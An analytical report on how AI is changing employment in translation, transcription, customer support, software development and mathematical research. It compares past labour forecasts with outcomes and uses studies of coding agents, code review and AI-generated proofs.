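There is little Canadian evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI, though growth was weaker for younger and less educated workers. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports on a later study by the agency of the fall in youth hiring. Head Topics' account of that study adds that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

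The Bank of Canada nevertheless found that since 2019 unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in jobs highly exposed to AI than in others, while workers left or lost the two kinds of job at about the same rate. The American, French and Canadian data all show that the weakness is in hiring, but they differ on how much AI has to do with it. Any hiring slowdown would hurt young people first, so their difficulties alone don't identify the cause. The American evidence for AI's role rests on the difference between exposed and unexposed jobs, which seems to be small in Canada.

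### Beginners and veterans in translation

Accounts conflict over which translators lose first. Many experienced translators told O'Connor that they refuse post-editing, and she reports that less skilled and less experienced people are taking their place. Inventory clerks followed the same pattern, but she sees the opposite in software, where AI has mostly helped senior people.

Newcomers in China say they can't get into the profession. 虎嗅网 describes a trained interpreter, Tianyi, who remembers when small forums, campus lectures and factory visits gave beginners a chance. Clients now want five or ten years of experience for important meetings. Exhibition work, where beginners could once practise, pays only 300 to 500 yuan a day and does little to qualify them for better jobs. In written translation, beginners earned 80 to 120 yuan per thousand characters in 2019, two to four times what the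 cheapest offers now pay, but Pan Ting, who translates patents, says rates for high-end specialist work have held steady.

Both accounts come from small numbers of interviews, and AI is only one of the causes in China, where the pandemic stopped in-person meetings and foreign companies then scaled back. But they may well describe entry into two different jobs. Post-editing is open to people with modest experience who will accept the rate. Specialist translation requires a record of earlier work, which beginners used to build on cheap, ordinary texts that machines now translate. People can therefore enter the profession as post-editors without getting closer to the specialist work that still pays decently.

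The veterans who leave are also partly choosing to. In the British survey, translators with more direct clients were less willing to post-edit, so refusing is easiest for those with other work. They lose income but keep their reputation and clients, while beginners lose the chance to gain either. On this evidence beginners probably lose more, although their losses are harder to see because employment figures don't count careers that never started.

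Autor and Thompson expect that if AI removes the first steps of many careers, new forms of training, similar to medical residencies and apprenticeships, will replace them. This is more likely where employers can keep the people they train. A translation agency has little reason to pay for a beginner's practice when she can leave for a competitor the following month.

In professions made up mostly of employees, hiring of people under 26 is likely to fall before pay does, so forecasters should watch it. Where most workers are freelancers, their rates are likely to fall first.

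## How earlier forecasts from these professions turned out

Translators, software developers and government statisticians have been forecasting the effects of machine translation and speech recognition for decades, so some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. The forecasts cover what machines will be able to do and when, how many people will still have jobs, and what those people will earn. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

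### A translator's nightmare from 2010

In 2010 Nicholas Hartmann, president of the American Translators Association, gave a keynote to a conference of machine translation developers. In *Real voices*, he described a stereotypical translator's nightmare in which almost the whole industry moves to machine translation and most translators are left with tedious post-editing at "burger-flipping wages." A very small group keeps poetry, literature, advertising and some sensitive business and diplomatic documents. Post-editors never gain the experience to join that group, so it dies out too.

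The nightmare resembles the last two stages of the four-stage pattern, but Hartmann did not predict it. He told the developers that well-informed translators knew it was exaggerated. So far, translation work has changed in the way the nightmare described, but to a lesser extent. Many translators now post-edit at sharply lower rates, but most of those surveyed in Britain in 2024 were still mainly writing their own text. Chinese beginners' complaints that they can't get experience fit the last step, though it is too early to say whether specialists are dying out.

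Hartmann's own view has held up less well. He argued that machine output was usable only for "gisting", or getting the rough sense of a text, and that only people could produce a real translation. His evidence was a German sentence about a dishwasher that a popular online tool had turned into nonsense. He also reported that many translators thought post-editing took much longer than translating, but Terribile's timings from 2019 to 2021 contradict this for most languages. One of Hartmann's arguments still holds. A 100-word medical report can be more than 99 per cent accurate and still be completely wrong if a single wrong letter changes "not" to "now" in a recommendation about a lobotomy. This is why clients in medicine still pay for checks.

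Some developers had made the opposite mistake. Hartmann recalled that 15 to 20 years earlier, they had expected fully automatic, high-quality translation to arrive soon and replace human translators. They were right that machines could learn to translate well, but they were early by at least two decades. Some influential translators reacted by dismissing the technology altogether.

### Decades or years

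Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI in 2023 that automation "plays out over decades, not years or months." His main evidence was that the number of American translators and interpreters grew by 19 per cent between 2010 and 2021, although their median income fell by 8 per cent after inflation. He expected more pressure on wages and thought a gradual decline over 10 to 20 years would give older translators time to retire and younger ones time to change careers.

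The number of jobs has fallen 5.6 per cent since he wrote, from 78,300 in 2023 to 73,900 in 2025. At that pace it would take about 24 years to halve, so "decades" still looks reasonable for translators and interpreters together.

Lee's forecast was wrong for freelancers on the big online marketplaces, whose work shrank much faster than the official count of jobs. He may also have been too cautious in thinking that AI might start to automate other office jobs within five to ten years, since employment of young Americans in the most exposed occupations was falling behind within three years.

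### Official employment projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for hundreds of occupations, and these provide the longest record to check. Some older figures are still available in reposts, such as Eagle Business Solutions' *Fastest growing occupations* (2014), and in reports by the language-industry news site Slator.

| Occupation | Period | Jobs at the start | Projected jobs at the end | Later count |
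|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators and interpreters | 2010–20 | 58,400 | 83,100 (+42%) | 69,400 in 2021 |
| | 2012–22 | 63,600 | 92,900 (+46%) | 78,300 in 2023 |
| | 2016–26 | 68,200 | 80,300 (+18%) | 73,900 in 2025 |
| | 2023–33 | 78,300 | 80,100 (+2%) | 73,900 in 2025 |
| | 2024–34 | 75,300 | 76,600 (+2%) | 73,900 in 2025 |
| | 2025–35 | 73,900 | 75,400 (+2%) | none yet |
| Medical transcriptionists | 2010–20 | 95,100 | 100,700 (+6%) | 49,530 in 2020, employees only |
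| | 2024–34 | 43,900 | 41,800 (−5%) | 42,000 in 2025 |
| | 2025–35 | 42,000 | 40,200 (−4%) | none yet |
| Customer service representatives | 2024–34 | 2,814,000 | 2,660,300 (−5%) | 2,666,000 in 2025 |
| | 2025–35 | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 (−5%) | none yet |
| Software developers | 2023–33 | 1,692,100 | 1,995,700 (+18%) | 1,717,800 in 2025 |
| | 2025–35 | 1,717,800 | 1,892,600 (+10%) | none yet |

In all nine rows with a later count, employment is below the path the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected. The worst miss was in medical transcription, where the 2010–20 edition projected 5,600 more jobs, but by 2020 the occupation had lost almost half its jobs. Much of that work probably went to doctors typing into electronic records, so a better forecast of speech recognition alone would not have prevented the error.

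The Bureau of Labor Statistics foresaw that customer support would shrink, but underestimated how fast. Its 2019–29 edition, as copied on the careers site MyFuture in *Customer Service Representatives*, projected a 2 per cent decline because of automation. In 2024 the Bureau counted 2,814,000 representatives and expected that number to fall by 153,700 over ten years. It fell by 148,000 in the first year, according to the Bureau's *Customer Service Representatives*, and the Bureau then projected a further 5 per cent decline from the lower number. Transcriptionists also lost 1,900 jobs in a year, most of the 2,200 the Bureau had expected them to lose in ten.

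The last three editions of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* each projected growth of about 2 per cent, but from a smaller number of jobs each time. In the 2012 edition, the Bureau explained that the jobs could not be entirely automated because computers could not yet match human translators. It gave the same explanation in the 2026 edition, with the words "in most cases" added.

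A fall over a single year may partly reflect how the Bureau estimates the numbers. But the numbers fell in three occupations at once, and worldwide call-centre employment, which Revelio Labs measures separately, has also been falling.

Software developers have done better than the early professions, but they are also behind the projection. Two years into the 2023–33 period, employers had added 25,700 developer jobs, less than half the number needed for steady progress towards the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure. The projected growth rate for developers and testers together has fallen from 25 per cent for 2021–31, according to Truity's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, to 10 per cent for 2025–35. In its own *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the Bureau still calls this much faster than average and expects AI to create demand for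 developers who build AI products.

### How the Bureau treats new technology

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects what would happen if the economy were at full employment in the final year and technology advanced at its historical pace. It does not call these projections forecasts. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, staff research new technologies but generally adjust the figures conservatively, and only where the evidence for a change is convincing.

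This rule delays the adjustment until a technology has already changed employment somewhere, which would explain why the projections for transcriptionists and translators turned downward so late. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has in the past. It says it has no data on how much AI will raise productivity in one industry compared with another, so any larger adjustment would be highly speculative. It adds that occupations have generally changed gradually, because employers take time to work out how to use new tools.

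In August 2026 the Bureau published AI exposure categories alongside its 2025–35 projections. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations are in the highest group, including web developers and customer service representatives. The Bureau combined five outside sources to create the categories. Three estimate what AI could do in each occupation, and two record what people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot for. The categories rank occupations against each other and do not indicate which will lose jobs, so forecasters can use them as little more than a list of occupations to watch.

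The Cleveland Fed (2026) judges that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' national projections perform reasonably well and notes that they got the direction of change right 86 per cent of the time between 2014 and 2024. That figure appears to be based on the 22 broad occupational groups in the Bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, since 19 out of 22 is 86 per cent. Only four of those groups shrank, so someone who predicted growth for every group would have done almost as well, with 18 right. For individual occupations, the Bureau's projections were more accurate than assuming each occupation would keep its share of total employment in 475 cases, and less accurate in 345.

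The Bureau's projections are least accurate about the size of changes. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the Bureau had historically underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The number of data scientists grew by 553 per cent, when the Bureau had projected 23 per cent. The Bureau has also made errors in the other direction.

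### What AI researchers expected

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones. Their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), gives the median year by which the researchers thought each milestone had an even chance of being reached. Four of the milestones match the early professions or simple programming, and the median year for all four was about 2024.

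| Milestone in the survey | Forecast | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Translate most kinds of text in popular languages as well as a fluent speaker of both who is not a trained translator | 2024 | about 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2022 at the earliest, and disputable |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a human operator without annoying customers more | 2024 | not clearly before 2025 |
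| Write clear, efficient code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 |

The dates in the last column are judgements, because nobody ran an agreed test for each milestone. The date for coding is the clearest, since OpenAI's Codex could write simple algorithms in 2021. For transcription, OpenAI's Whisper came close to human accuracy in English in 2022, but AI scribes still struggled with background noise and masks in the Veterans Health Administration's comparison. The date for telephone support is the most doubtful, because a voice bot can settle many calls without matching an operator on the rest, as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia found.

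Even so, the researchers' forecasts for translation, transcription and coding were off by no more than about three years, far closer than those of the developers Hartmann remembered. The researchers were looking only eight years ahead, at a time when neural networks were already improving quickly. They were also forecasting what AI would be able to do, and the matching jobs did not disappear when AI reached a milestone. The United States had more translators and interpreters in 2023 than in 2016.

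In the same survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but estimated that machines would not be able to do every occupation for about 120 years. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. When Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. People apparently think of obstacles to automating a whole job that they overlook when they consider its tasks. Neither question was about whether employers would replace anyone.

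### Radiologists

The best-known failed forecast in this area comes from Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Ten years later, hospitals still need radiologists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 28,200 in the United States in 2024 and expects 29,000 in 2034. It says AI makes them more efficient, but expects growing demand for healthcare to outweigh that gain in efficiency.

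Hinton was partly right about what software would be able to do, since it can match radiologists at finding some specific abnormalities. But radiologists also help choose the right scan, carry out procedures such as biopsies, discuss the results with other doctors and take legal responsibility for the report. Software that reads one kind of scan faster does none of these other tasks, and it lets a hospital scan more patients. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

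Hartmann had also used radiologists as his example in 2010. He said no responsible developer would offer patients a tool for reading their own X-rays without a radiologist. He was right about radiologists, but clients did use translation software instead of translators.

A hospital might treat transcriptionists and radiologists differently because of who signs the record. After a clinic dropped its transcriptionists, a doctor still signed the note, but radiologists sign their own reports. A forecaster who looked only at how well software could transcribe speech or read scans would have missed this difference.

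### The commonest error

Forecasts of employment have been wrong most often. The Bureau expected too many translators, transcriptionists and support agents, and Hinton expected too few radiologists. The Bureau mostly extended past employment trends and made little allowance for what the technology could do, while Hinton started from the technology and made little allowance for the rest of the job. Forecasts for the early professions based on past employment have mostly been too optimistic, even though the Bureau underestimated average growth across occupations over the same years, projecting 6.5 per cent for 2014–24 when the actual figure was 12.9 per cent.

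Errors about timing are also common, but their direction has changed. Developers in the early 1990s expected good machine translation decades before it arrived, while the researchers of 2016 expected AI to manage simple coding three years later than it did. It is too early to judge Translated's forecast, which is based on editing time. Outright errors about what machines could do, such as Hartmann's, come mainly from people who judged a machine by the mistakes it was making at the time.

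Forecasts about pay are harder to judge because few were precise. In June 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu predicted in Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* that most translators' incomes would probably fall, though perhaps not those of elite translators. Freelancers' rates have fallen, as he and Lee expected. But the median wage of translators and interpreters with employers rose from $57,090 in 2023 to $60,170 in 2025, roughly in line with prices. Official wage figures exclude the self-employed, so a forecast of falling pay can be right for many translators even when those figures rise.

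## Software development measured against the pattern

Software developers had AI code completion several months before they had ChatGPT to consult, so their profession entered the aid stage before the tool stage. Within three years of the first completion tools, agents were writing whole changes to a program, whereas translators had spent about twenty years with translation memory alone.

### From finished lines to finished changes

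In June 2022 GitHub, the largest site for sharing and reviewing code, launched Copilot, which suggested code as the developer typed (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*). *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who had such suggestions completed 26 per cent more tasks, though the range of uncertainty runs from about 6 to 46 per cent.

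Developers could then ask ChatGPT about error messages and unfamiliar code, but they had to copy its answers into their own programs. In September 2023 GitHub Copilot and its competitor Cursor put a chat window inside the editor. By the end of 2024, AI was helping to write about a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

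Coding agents arrived in early 2025. A developer describes a task and watches as the agent edits several files, runs the program, reads the errors and tries again. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent that works unattended. A developer assigns it a task, as they would to a colleague, and it returns a pull request, a proposed change that other people can review before it joins the shared code. This gave software development its equivalent of the full machine draft.

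### How much code agents write

At Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of new code before February 2025. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In September it wrote more than 90 per cent of code contributions, according to *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), a Europa Press report on the company's stock-market filing.

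The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explains that nobody knows how to convert one into the other. The volume of code is not much better. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and the company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, the filing gives an average of more than 45 times. Part of that jump may come from switching from the typical engineer to an average, which a few people running many agents can raise. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold.

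Most developers elsewhere rely on agents much less. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports on a survey of over 15,000 professionals between May and July. On average, they said that agents had written about 47 per cent of their previous month's code, and that they had written 38 per cent with some AI help and 27 per cent alone. These shares total 112 per cent because respondents chose from ranges, so the agents' true share is probably nearer 42 per cent. Only about 22 per cent of developers used agents for more than four-fifths of their code. The figure was 32 to 35 per cent in East Asia and around 16 per cent in Europe. Developers who work mainly in the older languages C and C++ still wrote 38 per cent of their code by hand.

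The share of people using agents at work every day rose from 14 per cent in 2025 to 37 per cent in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). By mid-2026, then, about a year after the first agents that could do whole tasks appeared, the average developer was between the aid stage and the post-editor stage.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months, and set no limit on their AI spending. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

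It is less certain how much of this doubling came from AI. He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, with developers whose AI use did not change at the time as the comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers gained about 12 per cent when they first used AI and more as they kept using it. The rest of the doubling reached everybody at once in early 2026. It may have come from better models and automatic reviewers, or from something unrelated to AI, so AI probably multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.1. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

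The developers don't seem to have split each pull request in two to reach the target of opening twice as many. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the additional ones included proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Developers worked more outside normal hours, but extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise. AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older parts of the code, an increase not statistically distinguishable from zero.

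The company's spending on Claude Code, its main coding agent, reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. If a reviewer costs $90 an hour and spends 15 minutes on a change, the review costs $22.50. Human review may therefore already cost more than the agent's work, which gives employers a reason to cut back on review next.

### Whether developers have become post-editors

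Developers who rely on agents partly fit the definition of a post-editor. They receive a full draft and check it, but they also write the instructions for it, whereas a translator works from a source text that somebody else wrote. Developers can also send a bad draft back with a sentence of explanation, while translators mostly correct it by hand, word by word.

In *It Still Takes a Programmer*, the programming author pragdave thinks little has changed. He argues that programmers have always been editors who arrange vague ideas, polish them and cut whatever isn't needed, and that typing was only the mechanical part. This describes an experienced developer's job well, but a beginner's less well, since beginners have mostly carried out tasks that somebody else defined.

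The clearest sign of the post-editor stage in translation was a separate, lower pay rate for checking. Salaried developers have no such rate, so the change shows up in how they spend their time. Survey evidence on this is mixed. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). Engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. Output was rising quickly elsewhere in the same period, so developers may be using the time they save to start more work. They may also be comparing themselves with their own AI-assisted work of a year earlier.

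At the company that doubled its output, human review quickly became less thorough. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one colleague fell from 89 to 68 per cent, so with the higher volume, roughly nine times as many changes went through without a colleague's review. The share that received a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Automatic review grew from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

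Translation agencies adopted post-editing around 2016, and clients were still dropping human review a decade later. This company began reducing human review within months of telling everyone to use AI. If other companies do the same, the post-editor stage in software could be short, and developers who retrain as reviewers may find companies automating review too.

### What a test can check

A translator has to check a draft by reading it, but a developer can run the code. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. A test runs part of the program on an input with a known correct answer and checks that the result matches. Both take almost no effort to repeat, so an AI agent can run them dozens of times and fix what fails before a person looks at the change.

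Tests probably make developers' work more exposed to AI, though people often cite them as a reason why software is safer than translation. They help the agent produce a better draft, and they lower the expected loss from skipping a human check, so more code goes without one.

Tests leave work for developers only where they miss faults, and they catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Suppose an agent writes the code that applies discounts in an online shop. The tests confirm that 10 per cent off £50 is £45, but nobody tests what happens when a customer returns one of two items. Six months later the shop finds it has been refunding returned items at full price. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may be based on the same misunderstanding of what the shop wanted. The wrong code then passes, much as a fluent mistranslation gets past a reader who doesn't check the original.

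A flat revert rate is therefore weak evidence that AI-written code is sound. Developers usually revert a change within days, when something visibly breaks. They are more likely to fix an older fault with a new change, and some faults may go unnoticed in components that thousands of companies use. Anthropic's Project Glasswing showed how long such faults can last. In its first weeks, an AI model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software, and people must have written most of that code. He et al. found no rise in bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes, but acknowledge that their measures miss later defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain.

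Companies that sell engineering data disagree about whether quality has fallen. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) concludes that volume is up and quality is down at every later stage of the work. Jellyfish, summarising a preliminary paper by two Harvard economists, reports that quality doesn't seem to be suffering. They may disagree because testing varies so much between companies. Google Cloud (2025) found that more changes lead to instability where automated testing is weak. Quality may also have improved during 2026. Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, reports that the share of builds that succeed on teams' main code had recovered by August from a five-year low.

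### More code, few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to measure what happens after code is written. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because by 2025 many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately. The table shows developers' output with all three generations of tools (completion, supervised agents and unattended agents) as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

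| Measure | Output with AI (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by 30 per cent. The researchers' explanation is that each step needs human effort as well as the output of the previous step. People have to decide whether a change fits the rest of the program and whether a version is ready for users, and AI gives them more to review in the same amount of time.

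The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so each is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in the code coming into one step would raise that step's output by 0.5 per cent. Without extra human effort, doubling the code would raise the output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26 per cent. After several such steps, very little of the original gain is left.

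A translation is nearly finished once somebody has corrected the draft, so a 66 per cent gain in post-editing speed is close to a 66 per cent gain in finished work. In software, writing code is an early step among several, so coding speed alone overstates how far a company can reduce its number of developers.

The release figure has weaknesses. Releases rose by less than pull requests, so each release now contains nearly twice as many changes, and users may be getting more from each one. Many companies also update their products continuously without packaging releases, and the study mostly covers public projects. But Harvard's Fiona Chen and James Stratton, using company data, also found that faster coding had not yet produced better business results. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes their November update, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655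 companies, as strong support for the view that people can't read code as fast as AI produces it.

The bottleneck helps developers only while people have to review and release software. If AI becomes good enough at those steps, releases should start to catch up with commits. Developers' output would then jump, and employers would have less need for the people who now do that work. The ratio of releases to commits is worth watching as a sign of this change.

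### Whether customers want that much software

The number of American software developers rose by 1.5 per cent between 2023 and 2025, a better result than in any of the early professions. But unattended agents only appeared in May 2025, so the count mostly reflects the aid stage. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect the next stage to be harder. It finds that across occupations between 2010 and 2023, demand for labour fell in the tasks most exposed to AI. In its model, an occupation loses more when its tasks are more exposed on average, and less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move to the others. Completion tools mainly affected the typing of code. Agents also debug, test and write up changes, which leaves developers fewer tasks to move to.

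Companies seem to have plenty of unmet internal demand for software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, total pull requests rose 3.1 times while pull requests per developer rose 2.09 times, so the number of people contributing code grew by about half. Some of the added contributors were managers who had gone back to programming, and the company may have been growing anyway, but it did not halve the team when output per developer doubled.

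Extra demand for software does not always create more work for developers, though. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so without AI nobody would have done it. Lower cost greatly increased the amount of software work Anthropic wanted done, as Bessen's theory predicts, but the company needed only one engineer to supervise it.

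Demand looks weaker among consumers. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four large marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and slightly on Google Play. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of these apps have almost no users. The new apps may be poor, people may need time to discover them, or most people may already have about as many apps as they want, just as Bessen's customers came to have enough clothes.

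Some of the new software comes from people who are not programmers. AI adoption raised managers' pull requests by about 86 per cent, a larger increase than for any other group. Demirer and colleagues left out tools such as Replit and Lovable, which serve mainly non-developers, so their estimates miss most software made by non-programmers. A shop owner who builds her own booking page with such a tool adds to the amount of software and may take a job from a freelancer.

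For now, demand has a limited effect on developers' total hours because finished output has risen so little. If output per developer rises by 30 per cent and prices fall to match, total hours fall by 12 per cent at a price elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 14 per cent at 1.5. If finished output had risen as much as commits, hours would fall by 40 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by 67 per cent at 1.5. The evidence so far suggests that demand is elastic enough to keep the number of developers roughly steady, although young developers are already losing out. It is much weaker evidence about what happens if agents take over the later steps.

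### Where each kind of work stands

| Kind of software work | Stage in late 2026 | Closest early profession |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to large, old systems | aid | specialist translation |
| New features in newer systems | post-editor | medical transcription, with the developer as the doctor |
| Routine code review | moving to residual specialist | customer support |
| Small websites, scripts and simple tools | clients can often do without a developer | illustration |
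| Deciding what to build | tool | none |

Old systems resemble patents and contracts because developers need knowledge that isn't in the code, such as why somebody wrote an odd rule fifteen years ago. AI's small effect on the older code at He's company fits this. The effect may not stay small, since the newer code there also used more modern languages, and it is unclear whether age or language made the difference.

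For new features, medical notes are a better comparison than translation. A doctor checks a draft note about a conversation they took part in, much as a developer checks draft code they asked for. Both know what they meant but still miss things the draft leaves out. The junior developer, who used to turn a senior colleague's intentions into code, corresponds to the transcriptionist.

In routine code review, automatic reviewers read nearly every change and people comment on a shrinking share of them, much as chatbots handle easy customer requests and pass the rest to human agents. But a dissatisfied customer can ask for a human agent, whereas nobody complains when a change that should have had a human reviewer doesn't get one.

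Small websites and tools are the software work most like illustration, because a client can try the result and see whether it works. But the client can't see whether a booking form exposes customers' addresses, so some will still pay for a check. Most freelancers who build such tools probably won't be hired to do these checks, and they are the developers most likely to lose work without ever having been post-editors of AI code.

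## Research measured against the pattern

Researchers usually choose a question, find an approach, carry it out, check the result and explain it to others. In 2026 AI took over much of the middle three steps in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where some leading researchers had thought their work was safe. Most laboratory and social scientists seem to have used it mainly for side tasks.

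### From getting unstuck to supplying the main ideas

In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that AI could get a competent researcher unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes his account of a session with GPT-5 that illustrates the aid stage. The model got things wrong, Aaronson explained how he knew, and after a few rounds it gave him something better.

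In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, as believing that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had not seen a language model produce a genuinely new idea. The blog did not disagree, and compared AI to an early-career graduate student, but it warned that this could change quickly.

On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees. Suppose an electricity company wants to connect a hundred towns and knows what a line between each pair would cost. The minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of lines that connects them all. Computer scientists already had a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, but it makes random choices. The best method without random choices was slower by a factor that stays below five for any network a computer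 could store. For decades nobody had managed to remove that factor. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Aaronson's wife Dana, also a theorist, spent about two years trying.

Khanna and his colleagues removed it. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their part was to verify the proof carefully, then simplify and clarify it, much as translators post-edit a machine's draft. The paper came 14 months after Aaronson's remark, whereas software developers took almost three years to get from code completion to agents that work unattended.

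The three authors are better off than most post-editors. They chose the question, their names are on the paper, and nobody has cut their pay because a machine wrote the draft. Their case is also striking, and other papers in the field still describe a smaller role for AI. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on the related problem of finding the shortest routes through a network, credits two versions of Astra in its acknowledgement with helping to develop some of the proofs and draft the text. That paper belongs in the aid stage, or somewhere between the two stages.

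### What a proof checker settles

Checking a translation takes a reader who knows both languages, and a software test catches only the faults somebody thought to test for. Mathematicians have a stronger check in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A small program at its core accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. If it accepts the last step, the theorem is true in every case, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

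In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which implies the original 1859 hypothesis about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading it at one line a second, 40 hours a week, would take more than two years. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the code passed when members of the Lean community compiled it independently, before people had had time to understand the argument.

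People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, which have no negatives, so a careless statement can be true for a reason nobody intended. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. For correctness alone, mathematics has therefore crossed the review threshold described earlier. Checking every line by hand takes a lot of work and would prevent almost no errors.

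Checking a proof in Lean doesn't explain why the theorem is true. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI proof that rules out a large class of quantum speed-ups, and experts have since worked through and understood it. Nobody had done this for the Riemann proof when DeepTech reported on it. Explaining a proof has become a separate job, and it may take longer than finding the proof. AI can help with the explanation, as it did in the shortest-path paper.

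Laboratory and social scientists have no equivalent of Lean. Suppose an AI system drafts a paper finding that a drug lowers blood pressure by eight points. Software can recompute the average from the data, but it can't determine from the paper whether the nurses measured the patients properly. Somebody has to check in person or run the trial again. Similarly, a proof checker could confirm the algebra behind Llanos-Paredes and Frey's estimate of the jobs lost to Google Translate, but not the assumptions. People will therefore probably have to do the checking for much longer in these fields, and well-written drafts may make it harder.

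AI adoption in research is also at an earlier stage. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists from February and March, in which more than 80 per cent had tried chatbots in their research but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents. Recent physics graduates use AI at work to write code, automate repetitive tasks and learn new concepts, according to Physics Today's *Recent physics degree recipients use AI at work*. The social science figures are nine months old and have probably risen, because developers' daily use of agents more than doubled within about a year.

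### Research at AI companies

AI research lies between mathematics and laboratory science. A computer can run most of the experiments, but nobody can prove that a model is honest.

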